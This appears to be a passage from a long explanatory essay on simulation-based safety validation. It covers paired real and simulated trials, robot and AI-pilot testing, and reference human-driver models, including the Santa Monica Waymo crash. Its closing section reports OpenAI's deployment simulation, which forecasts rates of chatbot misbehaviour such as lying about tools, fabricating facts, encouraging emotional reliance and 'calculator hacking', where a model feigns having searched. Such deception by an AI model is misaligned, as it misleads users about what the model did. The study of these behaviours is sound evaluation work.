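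The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported the regulation but called its simulation requirements "extremely prescriptive", partly because they extend to the qualifications of individual staff. It also complained that "sufficient" validation is never defined, so manufacturers could face open-ended demands for tests. The second complaint is stronger. A competent team can still produce a bad simulator, and staff qualifications don't show how far the simulated shuttle overshoots. With a stated limit, such as an error of no more than half a metre in 95 per cent of stops, both sides would know when validation was complete, although the limit would have to vary between vehicles and tests.

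Regulators haven't settled this for vehicle testing in general either. Most participants at a May 2026 workshop, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, wanted to base wider rules for virtual tests on the automated-driving text. They still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility.

### Correcting a simulated rate with paired runs

Real trials can also correct the failure rate that the simulator gives. The town picks some simulated runs at random and repeats each one on a closed site, with the same speeds, timing and road surface, and with dummies for pedestrians. A simulated run and its real repeat make a pair. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, then

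corrected rate = simulated rate + average (real − simulated) over the pairs.

Suppose a failure means hitting the dummy or stopping less than a metre from it. In 10,000 simulated runs, the shuttle fails 2 per cent of the time. The town then completes 200 pairs of real and simulated runs. The shuttle fails in both runs in 4 pairs and only in the real run in 6, and in the other 190 it fails in neither. The average difference is 6/200, or 3 percentage points, so the corrected failure rate is 2 + 3 = 5 per cent.

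The uncertainty comes from both sets of runs. The differences have a variance of 0.03 − 0.03² = 0.0291, so the standard error of the corrected rate is

√(0.0291/200 + 0.02 × 0.98/10,000) ≈ 0.0121.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives about 2.4 percentage points on either side.

| Evidence | Estimated failure rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated runs alone | 2% | 1.7% to 2.3% |
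| 200 real runs alone | 5% | 2.0% to 8.0% |
| Both, with the correction | 5% | 2.6% to 7.4% |

The simulated runs alone give the narrowest interval but the least accurate estimate. With a limit of 3 per cent, the town would have passed the shuttle based on those runs. The corrected interval still includes 3 per cent, so the town can't be sure that the shuttle exceeds the limit, but it has no good evidence that the shuttle meets it. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs, so a million more simulated runs would hardly reduce it.

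To get an equally narrow interval without the simulator, the town would need about 320 real runs instead of 200. The size of this reduction depends on whether the simulator fails in the same runs as the real shuttle. If the 4 simulated failures had occurred in runs where the real shuttle succeeded, the corrected rate would still be 5 per cent, but the interval would widen to between 1.3 and 8.7 per cent, and the town would do better to ignore the simulator. Statisticians handle this by giving the simulated results a weight between 0 and 1, with a weight near 0 for a simulator whose failures don't match the real ones.

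The pairs have to be a random sample of the same kinds of run as the 10,000. If the town does all its real trials on dry afternoons, the correction applies only to dry afternoons. The team also can't use the same 200 pairs both to adjust the simulator and to show that the adjusted simulator is accurate. If it finds that all six missed failures involved low sun and improves how the simulator models glare, it needs new pairs to measure the remaining error.

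Pairing doesn't help much with very rare failures. Even if the real shuttle had completed all 200 trials without a failure, its failure rate could still have been as high as 1.5 per cent under the 3/*n* rule. To support a claim of 1 in 100,000, the town would need about 300,000 real trials without a failure, and it wanted the simulator so that it could avoid running that many. For such failures, it has to rely on component checks, safety margins and reports from vehicles in service.

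### Simulated and real robot trials

Robot arms are good subjects for paired tests because a failed grasp seldom hurts anyone. Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combined many simulated trials with a smaller number of real and simulated pairs, using a general form of the correction above called prediction-powered inference. This reduced the number of real trials needed for similarly tight bounds on the robots' performance by at least 20 to 25 per cent, a useful reduction that still left most of the real trials to be run.

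Many robot studies use an easier test, which is whether the simulator ranks competing systems correctly. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) matched the simulated images and arm movements to the real set-up without copying the whole room. They found a strong correlation between simulated and real performance on tasks such as picking up objects and opening drawers.

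Success rates in simulation can correlate strongly with real ones and still be far from them. Suppose three robots succeed in 40, 60 and 80 per cent of real attempts, and in 85, 90 and 95 per cent of simulated ones. The correlation is 1, and the simulator ranks the robots correctly. But if the pass mark is 75 per cent, all three pass in simulation and only one would in reality. A developer could use this simulator as it is to choose between three versions, but a regulator deciding whether any of them is safe enough would first need to correct the rates using real trials.

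Li and colleagues also used a measure that penalises a simulator for putting two systems in the wrong order, and the penalty grows with the real difference between them. Swapping robots at 60 and 61 per cent therefore brings only a small penalty. The measure penalises only errors in order, so the simulator in the example would still get a perfect score.

Newer simulators learn from video instead of using hand-written physics. The developer trains a model to generate the next images from the current ones and the robot's commands, so the robot acts inside a video that the model produces as it goes. The developer doesn't have to write equations for how a towel crumples, but the generated towel may pass through the gripper, and small errors can build up over a long run.

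In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025), Quevedo, Liang and Yang tested such a simulator, using another AI model to judge from the video whether the robot had succeeded. The simulator preserved the relative ranking of the robots' control systems. It tended to underestimate their performance when their actions resembled the training data and overestimate it when the actions were unfamiliar. Realistic contact with objects remained difficult to simulate. Overestimating is the worse error when simulation results decide whether a system can be deployed, because a new system is likely to take unfamiliar actions, and its performance will then tend to be overestimated.

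Google DeepMind ran a larger comparison in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), with eight versions of its robot control software, five tasks and more than 1,600 real trials. The video simulator predicted which versions would do better, including in scenes with new objects and backgrounds. The researchers also used it to look for unsafe behaviour. A simulator can be useful for this even if its predicted rates are wrong, because the team can take any dangerous behaviour it finds and repeat it under controlled conditions. Finding no dangerous behaviour would be weak evidence of safety, because the video model may be unable to generate an accident that could happen in reality.

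### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) took AI pilots from simulated air combat to a real aircraft in just over two years. In August 2020, eight teams entered AI systems in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials. The winning system, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated fights.

The simulator gave the AI its opponent's exact position. A real aircraft has to work this out from radar, cameras or other sensors, which can be late or wrong or lose the target. Having the exact position helped the AI most in head-on passes, when it had only a moment to shoot and a small error in position would have spoiled its aim. The 5–0 score was therefore good evidence that the AI could manoeuvre and shoot with perfect information, but it couldn't show how the AI would fight with an ordinary radar.

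The programme then moved to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can fly under the control of experimental software with safety pilots on board. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes several flights in December 2022 against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons. The programme manager reported no major problems but some differences from the simulation results, which he said he had expected.

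It was sensible to fly the real aircraft against simulated opponents first, because this tested the simulated aerodynamics, the controls and the delays in the computers without risking a collision with a second aircraft. If the AI turned too late, engineers could look for the cause in the vehicle before adding a real opponent that might behave unexpectedly.

By September 2023 the AI was flying against a crewed F-16. According to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), the teams had flown the X-62A 21 times since December 2022 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. They began the dogfights with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to head-on encounters in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. DARPA didn't announce who won, but the safety pilots didn't have to take over during the dogfights.

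These flights replaced several assumptions with measurements, but there were too few of them to establish a low failure rate. Even if all 21 had been independent dogfights with identical software, seeing no takeovers would be consistent with a true takeover rate of about 13 per cent. The software changes weaken the evidence further.

A live flight alone also doesn't remove the assumption of perfect information. If the other aircraft transmits its position by radio, the AI still receives information that an enemy would try to hide. Testing the assumption requires the AI to find its opponent with the sensors it would carry in combat, against a pilot who is free to jam them.

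## Comparing the system with an assumed human driver

Suppose an accurate simulator shows that the town's shuttle hits 3 of every 1,000 pedestrians who run out in front of it. The town still has to decide whether that is good enough, usually by comparing the shuttle with a human driver in the same situation. The UN rules for automated driving require a system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. That driver is hypothetical, so someone has to choose how soon he notices a danger, how hard he brakes, whether he may swerve and how fast he was going beforehand. Like Boeing's assumption that its pilots would respond immediately, these choices can determine whether the system passes.

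### Why the standard needs a model

Once automated vehicles have driven enough miles, a regulator can compare their crash rate with that of human drivers without having to model a driver. Before release, they haven't driven enough miles for this comparison. A crash rate also can't show whether a good driver would have avoided a particular crash, and Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) point out in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that a low overall rate can hide poor results in some situations.

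Testers could put real people through the same scenarios in a driving simulator, but, as in the operator trials, a given event surprises each person only once. In a Canadian experiment, a car failed to give way to each of 52 participants three times. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) reused the data in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, but kept only each person's first response because the later ones suggested that people anticipated the conflict. At one usable response per person, a test with thousands of scenarios would need thousands of people, and testing the next software update would need thousands more.

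A reference driver is a computer model of a human with assumed attention, reaction time and braking. A team can run it through every scenario as often as it likes, but agreeing on the assumptions is difficult. According to GlobalAutoRegs, proposed UN guidance treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept and does not presume that any one approach is better. Each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the concept, with allowance for national differences. Two manufacturers could then meet the same standard using different reference drivers, and the authority would have to judge whether either was too easy to outperform.

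### The two drivers in UN Regulation No. 157

An older UN rule, Regulation No. 157, is more specific. In force since January 2021, it covers systems that keep a car in its lane and take over the whole driving task for part of a journey. It includes two reference driver models that can guide the authority in deciding which crashes are preventable. The models cover three situations: a car cuts in, a car ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes.

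When a car cuts in, the first model works as follows.

1. The driver ignores the other car while it stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its own lane.
2. Once it strays further, he takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to get to the brake.
3. He brakes only if he would otherwise reach the other car in less than 2 seconds.
4. His braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s².

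At 60 km/h, the driver in the first model travels about 19 metres in the 1.15 seconds before he starts to brake. The second model uses fuzzy logic, which treats danger as a matter of degree. Its driver brakes gently, at up to 4 m/s², when a risk is developing, and at up to 6 m/s² when a crash is close. Neither driver can swerve.

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from a large American study that had recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each case a slower car had cut in and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers removed the volunteer's braking from the recording, held the car at constant speed and let each model take over. The first model generally braked later than the volunteers and crashed in three cases. The second generally braked much earlier than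 the volunteers, possibly because it overreacted to small sideways movements.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the first model, because the sample excludes drivers who reacted late and crashed. However, only three of the 685 events from which the researchers drew their cases were crashes, so few such drivers are missing. Three crashes in 38 cases is still a poor record for a driver who is supposed to be competent and careful.

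If the reference driver crashes too, the authority may regard the automated car's crash as unpreventable. If the reference driver is assumed to brake late, the authority can excuse crashes that an ordinary attentive person would have avoided. A car could also fail despite doing no worse than good human drivers if the reference driver is overcautious. The regulation gives no sources for the first model's values, although the Japanese carmakers' association has published some background on them.

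The results also depend on how testers describe a scenario. For example, they might define a cut-in by the gap when the other car starts to move over or when it crosses the line. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) examines such choices for the three situations in Regulation No. 157, and reports that their influence depends on the type of scenario, the driver model and the criteria for passing. A manufacturer that reports only the reaction time of its reference driver therefore leaves out other assumptions that affect whether the system passes.

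### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, calls its reference driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". The model represents someone who is sober, awake and looking at the danger when it appears. No one drives like this all the time, because everyone sometimes glances at a mirror or reaches for something.

NIEON's reaction time isn't fixed. Waymo's researchers fitted it to recordings of people who had their eyes on the road, and found that people respond faster when a situation becomes surprising quickly. In simplified form,

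response time = *c* + *m* × ramp-up time,

where the ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to become clear, and *c* and *m* come from the human data. A child who runs out has a short ramp-up time, while a car that drifts slowly out of its lane has a long one. Lowering *c* makes the driver quicker in every situation, much like choosing a faster group of people. Waymo uses a lower *c* for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles, so its pass mark is stricter where a crash is more likely to injure someone.

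The model also has an advantage over real drivers, who have to choose a manoeuvre before knowing how it will turn out. Waymo simulates each conflict with NIEON braking, swerving left and swerving right, then counts the best of the three results.

To pass, Waymo's software must do at least as well as NIEON within each group of similar conflicts, across all conflicts with vehicles, and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. Good results with cars therefore can't make up for poor results with cyclists. The software is compared with NIEON on both the number of collisions and the number of serious-injury events. A collision with a pedestrian counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated probability of serious injury is at least 10 per cent for an adult or 1.5 per cent for a child.

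Waymo also checks that the scenarios separate good drivers from bad ones. It varies NIEON's reaction time and tests whether the failure rate changes by more than chance would explain. If every version of NIEON avoids a crash, or none does, the scenario is too easy or too hard to reveal much about the software, so Waymo adds other scenarios.

These tests cover only conflicts that another road user starts, and Waymo uses different methods to look for equipment failures and other problems. The scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, so the results don't give a crash rate. The more important limit is that NIEON's performance counts from the moment of surprise, when both drivers are already at a given speed in a given place. A system can therefore beat NIEON by reacting quickly to dangers that a more cautious driver would have prepared for.

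### Replaying fatal crashes with both drivers

Waymo has used NIEON to evaluate its system on fatal crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers from a ten-year period in the part of Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operates. In simulation, they replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's dangerous move, once with Waymo's software and once with NIEON.

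| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts simulated | 16 | 16 |
| Collisions avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

NIEON reduced the severity of five of its six remaining collisions, but not the sixth. It left 16 per cent of the original injury risk, more than twice the 7 per cent that Waymo's software left.

The evidence on avoided collisions is weaker. The researchers report that Waymo's software did better on injury risk in every simulated event. If so, it avoided the same ten collisions as NIEON and two more. If each driver were equally likely to be the one that avoided the collision whenever their results differed, Waymo would avoid both of those extra collisions a quarter of the time. Sixteen conflicts from one suburban area also can't represent driving in San Francisco or on a school street.

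NIEON is a demanding benchmark. In simulation, it avoided most of a set of real fatal crashes, and the software matched or beat it. The researchers, who include NIEON's developers, distinguish the ability to avoid entering a conflict from the ability to avoid a collision once in one, and they measured only the second.

### The Santa Monica crash

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went round its front and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h),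 braked and struck her with its front right corner. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries that didn't require an ambulance.

The weather was clear and the road was dry. The speed limit at that point, which was still in a school zone, was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* states that the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said the difference demonstrates its system's safety benefit. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so if the estimate is right, the system's quick reaction may have spared her a serious injury.

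Reviewers can approve a model without checking how a company applies it to a particular crash. Waymo's post doesn't give the distance to the girl, the human reaction time or the braking rate, so a reader can't reproduce the 14 mph figure.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation five days after the crash. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time and how the system is meant to behave around schools, including whether it obeys speed limits.

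Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, made the same point against the 14 mph comparison. His *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* argues that models like NIEON measure the reaction to a child who is already visible and leave out whether the driver should have been more careful beforehand. A child stepping out between cars is an ordinary event at school drop-off. He told Axios, for *Robot vs. human*, that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos or taken another route. He also noted that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

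Koopman is right about the model, but his objection doesn't show that the car was driving carelessly. The car was going 8 mph below the limit, which he couldn't have known from Waymo's statement. It may have slowed because of the children or been picking up speed after the turn. Many human drivers would have been going faster. Riggs, an outside expert quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, said that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people, and that a faster car would have caused a much worse collision.

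Waymo's car may have done better than a typical driver, and better than an attentive driver going the same speed, but worse than a careful driver who had slowed down. Only the comparison with the careful driver tests the standard in the UN rules, and it requires assumptions about that driver's speed as well as reaction time.

The investigations could supply some of the missing facts. NHTSA asked Waymo for video of the 30 seconds before impact, its simulations of the event, and an account of how its cars recognise school zones and groups of children. In the public copy of Waymo's reply, the answers are blank. The NTSB's March 2026 account does not determine the probable cause. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports a separate NHTSA query, opened in November, into how 2,895 Waymo vehicles behave around school buses. That query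 does not resolve any questions about this crash.

### An invented example of impact speed

The following example is invented and does not reconstruct the Santa Monica crash. Its distance and braking rate are chosen to give impact speeds close to those Waymo reported.

A child steps out at a distance *D* in front of a car travelling at speed *v*. The driver takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate *b*. The car covers *vt* before the braking starts, which leaves *D* − *vt* for slowing down. Its speed when it reaches the child is

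impact speed = √(*v*² − 2*b*(*D* − *vt*)).

If the number under the root is zero or negative, the car stops in time. If *vt* is greater than *D*, the car reaches the child before the driver brakes and hits her at full speed.

Let *D* be 5 metres and *b* be 7 m/s². At 17 mph, or 7.6 m/s, a driver who reacts in 0.2 seconds travels 1.5 metres before braking and has 3.5 metres left. A driver who reacts in 0.5 seconds has 1.2 metres left.

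| Speed when the child appears | Reaction time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 0.2 s | Hits her at about 7 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.5 s | Hits her at about 14 mph |
| 17 mph | 1.15 s | Hits her at 17 mph, before braking |
| 15 mph | 0.2 s | Stops about 45 cm short |
| 12 mph | 0.5 s | Stops about 25 cm short |

The first driver looks very good compared with the second, since 0.3 seconds of reaction time halve the impact speed. The first driver fails compared with the last, who reacts as slowly as the second but had already slowed to 12 mph. A tester who starts every reference driver at the automated car's own speed will miss this last comparison.

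The 1.15 seconds in the third row come from the first driver model in Regulation No. 157, which is for motorway traffic and shouldn't be used for a child outside a school. The row still shows how much a slow reference driver can make a system look better. An automated car could hit the child at 16 mph and still count as better than a human when compared with that driver.

The driver who needs 0.5 seconds to react can stop in time only if he arrives at less than about 12.5 mph. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the limit is nearly 16 mph. An automated car that reacts faster than a careful human can therefore drive faster and be as safe. How much faster depends on how far away children are when they appear, which testers would have to measure on real streets with parked cars.

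### A reference driver who can anticipate

In June 2026 Waymo announced a newer model, the Reference Driver (ReD), which its researchers developed with Delft University of Technology. It is based on active inference, a neuroscience theory in which people act to keep surprise low. Waymo (2026) says that ReD can model how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids getting into conflicts. If ReD can do that on a school street, it would answer much of Koopman's objection.

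The simulated driver that Schumann and colleagues describe judges another vehicle's approach by how fast its image grows, and misses growth too slow to see. He imagines many paths the vehicle might take, and at first expects it to obey the rules. When events stop matching his plan, surprise builds up. Once it reaches a threshold, he tries a limited number of new plans, which may combine braking and steering, and picks the best one he finds. In one simulated case, a car ahead brakes hard and the driver starts braking 1.4 seconds later, after taking 0.6 seconds to perceive it, 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 to move his foot.

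The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human data from two situations, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. They then tested it, without further adjustment, on the Canadian experiment with the car that fails to give way. The model's typical reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the participants'. This is good evidence that the model can handle a new situation, although each of the experiment's two versions had only 26 human responses.

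A model can resemble human drivers without driving competently and carefully. When the oncoming car crossed at a medium angle, most human participants crashed, and the model crashed in about 82 per cent of runs. When the researchers let it consider ten times as many plans, it crashed in about 52 per cent. The first version is closer to real people under pressure, but an automated car could match it while crashing in four out of five runs. A regulator would have to decide whether "competent" means driving as well as people do or as well as they should, because human data can't answer that question.

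The published tests also don't show the caution that Santa Monica called for. All three situations involve one other vehicle. In the tests with the braking car, the driver starts at the speed he wants to keep. The researchers write that the model needs more perceptual variables to detect a pedestrian moving into the street, and more work on several road users hidden behind objects. An earlier version did cover driving past blocked views, so the claim about anticipation is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that ReD slows down outside a school as a careful parent would.

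Four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo, which has an interest in how hard its reference driver is to beat. The company has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so university researchers can check the model on cases Waymo didn't choose, and school streets at drop-off time would be a good first case.

The town can set the reference driver's speed without a complete theory of driving, by measuring how fast bus drivers with good safety records pass the school when children are arriving. Suppose they typically slow to 18 km/h, and drive at 28 km/h at other times. The town then starts its reference driver at 18 km/h in every school-hour scenario, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds. If a child appears 5 metres ahead and both vehicles brake at 7 m/s², the reference driver stops in time. A shuttle that arrives at 27 km/h and reacts in 0.2 seconds hits the child at about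 10 km/h, so it fails the test. Measured speeds also protect the supplier, because the town can't fail the shuttle for exceeding a walking pace that none of its own drivers keep to.

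## Simulating a language model's deployment before release

A company with a popular chatbot can predict what people will type to a new model from the millions of messages they have already sent. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI uses these messages to forecast how often an unreleased model will misbehave. The researchers call this method deployment simulation.

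### Replaying real conversations

The method has five steps.

1. Researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in software that resembles the real service as closely as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the researchers' list.
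4. The researchers add any important new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each one, and measure how often it occurs.
5. After release, they apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model.

Suppose a customer asked a shop's chatbot about a late parcel, then wrote "Can you just refund me?" The old model replied that it would pass the request on. The simulation deletes that reply and has the candidate model answer instead. The candidate might claim to have issued the refund, although it has no way to do so. If it makes such false claims in 12 of 100,000 replayed conversations, the forecast is 12 per 100,000 replies.

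The testers assume that customers will ask the new model for the same things as the old one, though they don't have to assume anything about how customers phrase their requests. They also assume that the grader detects misbehaviour and that any tools the model uses work as they would in the real service.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used only the "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, of which eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search.

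The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, conversations from business accounts, conversations with attached files, and conversations in software that other companies had built on the models. A shop that runs its own support agent on GPT-5.4 therefore can't assume the forecasts apply to its customers.

### Forecasting which rates rise and fall

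OpenAI already tests new models on "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Nine of the 20 categories have such a set. In those nine, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

Prompts chosen because an old model handled them badly can be a poor guide to how a new model will behave in real use. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in real use, but the share of unsafe answers to the difficult prompts in that category rose from 1.8 to 4.1 per cent.

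Extremism accounts for part of the gap between the two methods. Every model gave unsafe answers to 0.0 per cent of the difficult extremism prompts, so those prompts predicted no change in three cases where the real rate did change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. Only four of the 13 changes came with GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers fixed their forecast before seeing the real rates. The simulation predicted all four and the difficult prompts two, which favours the simulation, though four is a small number of cases.

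### Forecasting the rates themselves

The rate of each misbehaviour is harder to forecast. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15. Some errors were much larger, as these examples for GPT-5.4 show. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Simulated forecast | Real rate, GPT-5.4 | Earlier real rate, GPT-5.2 |
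|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

The rate of lying about tools had more than tripled, and the simulation still forecast it to within 5 per cent. Its forecast was 21 times too low for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

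Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between forecast and real rates of misbehaviour was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. It was high partly because misbehaviours that are common in one release tend to stay common in the next. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

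The researchers therefore tested whether the simulation beat the assumption that nothing would change. Their score penalises a forecast for making the observed number of incidents improbable. For a real rate *θ* and a forecast *p*, both small, the penalty per reply is approximately

*p* − *θ* ln *p*,

which is lowest when *p* equals *θ*. The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

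This score gives the most weight to common misbehaviours. The forecast for fabricated facts was only 2.5 times too low, but it hurt the simulation's score, relative to reusing the old rate, more than the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking did, because fabricated facts were nine times as common. The simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded, but its deficit would have more than doubled if lying about tools, its best result, were excluded. Twenty categories with such unequal weights are not enough to show which method is better.

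The simulation's error was smaller than that of the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. However, grouping categories by how much they changed puts the old rates at a disadvantage, since a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group. Developers also can't group categories this way before release, because they don't yet know which rates will change.

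### Using the forecasts as a gate

Suppose a company passed a model in a category only if its forecast rate was at most 20 per 100,000. This limit is hypothetical, and a real company would choose stricter ones for the most harmful content. The simulation would have wrongly passed GPT-5.4 in three categories (emotional reliance, calculator hacking, and claims by the model to have had experiences in the physical world) and wrongly failed it in one. Using the old rates as the forecast would have wrongly passed it in three categories and wrongly failed it in two.

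The direction of the errors matters more to a regulator than their average size. GPT-5.4's real rate was more than twice the forecast in five of the 20 categories, and less than half the forecast in none. If later releases show the same pattern, a developer should set its forecast limit well below the rate it is willing to accept in use. With a threefold margin, a developer willing to accept a rate of 20 in use would pass only forecasts below about 7. Of the three false passes, only calculator hacking would then remain, because no reasonable margin would have been enough to prevent it.

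### Corrections to the preregistered forecasts

Williams and colleagues registered their predictions and tests for the GPT-5.4 study before seeing the results. They then changed the forecasts once and later corrected errors in the comparison. The table gives the probability of a result at least as favourable to the simulation as the one observed, if the simulation were no better than its rival.

| Version | When the researchers fixed it | Against unchanged rates | Against difficult prompts |
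|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 6 March 2026, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecast | 20 April, after release but before they saw the real rates | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected analysis | After they saw the real rates | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The revision made the simulated service more realistic but did not change the categories or tests. The revised forecasts were still blind, because nobody on the team looked at the real rates until 21 April, but they came too late to inform the release. Only the first forecasts could have informed it, and they didn't clearly beat either alternative.

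The later corrections removed two errors that had favoured the simulation. One was in the estimates from the difficult prompts, and the other was a copying mistake that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of unchanged rates look much worse than it was. The researchers published all three versions and say that the last comparison with the difficult prompts shouldn't count as confirmation, even though its p-value of 0.047 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The simulation probably predicts harmful content better than the difficult prompts do, but it has not yet been shown to predict better overall than assuming last month's rates will continue. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing forecasts for its next few releases and leaving them unchanged.

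### Separating simulator errors from changes in use

A forecast can be wrong because the replay software differs from the real service, or because people use the new model differently. The researchers separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release as well as on those from GPT-5.2. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / forecast).

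The first ratio compares real use with a replay of the same model on the same kind of conversation, so it isolates errors in the software. The second compares two replays in the same software, so it isolates the change in conversations. Suppose the forecast for some misbehaviour is 10 per 100,000, the replay on new conversations gives 20, and the real rate is 15. The change in conversations doubled the rate, but the software overstates the real rate by a third. The two errors partly cancel, as with the shuttle's simulated cameras and brakes, so the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.5.

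For GPT-5.4, the software caused most of the largest errors. With perfect software, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated replies differently from the real service, which they say they have since fixed.

This full separation is possible only after release, because it requires conversations with the new model. Before then, a developer can still check the software by replaying the current model on its own conversations. If the model hacks the calculator much less often in the replay than it did in deployment, something is wrong with the replay, and the forecast for the next model will probably be too low as well.

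Use can also change while a single model is deployed. For the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting its instructions to the models during those weeks. The researchers had sampled conversations from long periods to cover more kinds of use, and now think that sampling the most recent ones might have been better.

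### Finding misbehaviour that nobody has listed

A count covers only the categories on the list, so the audit in the third step matters as much as the forecasts. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran their audit on a simulated release of that model and found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have found it before release. The result is useful, but it comes from a single, easy case, because calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour that OpenAI measured in GPT-5.1.

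For GPT-5.4, an audit of roughly 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred more than about 3 times per 100,000 conversations. At that rate, a behaviour should appear about 20 times in the sample, and very rarely fewer than ten. This conclusion assumes the auditor is capable enough to notice any kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times. That is plausible for crude failures, but a subtle one, such as slightly slanted advice on a political question, could appear hundreds of times and still look like an ordinary answer.

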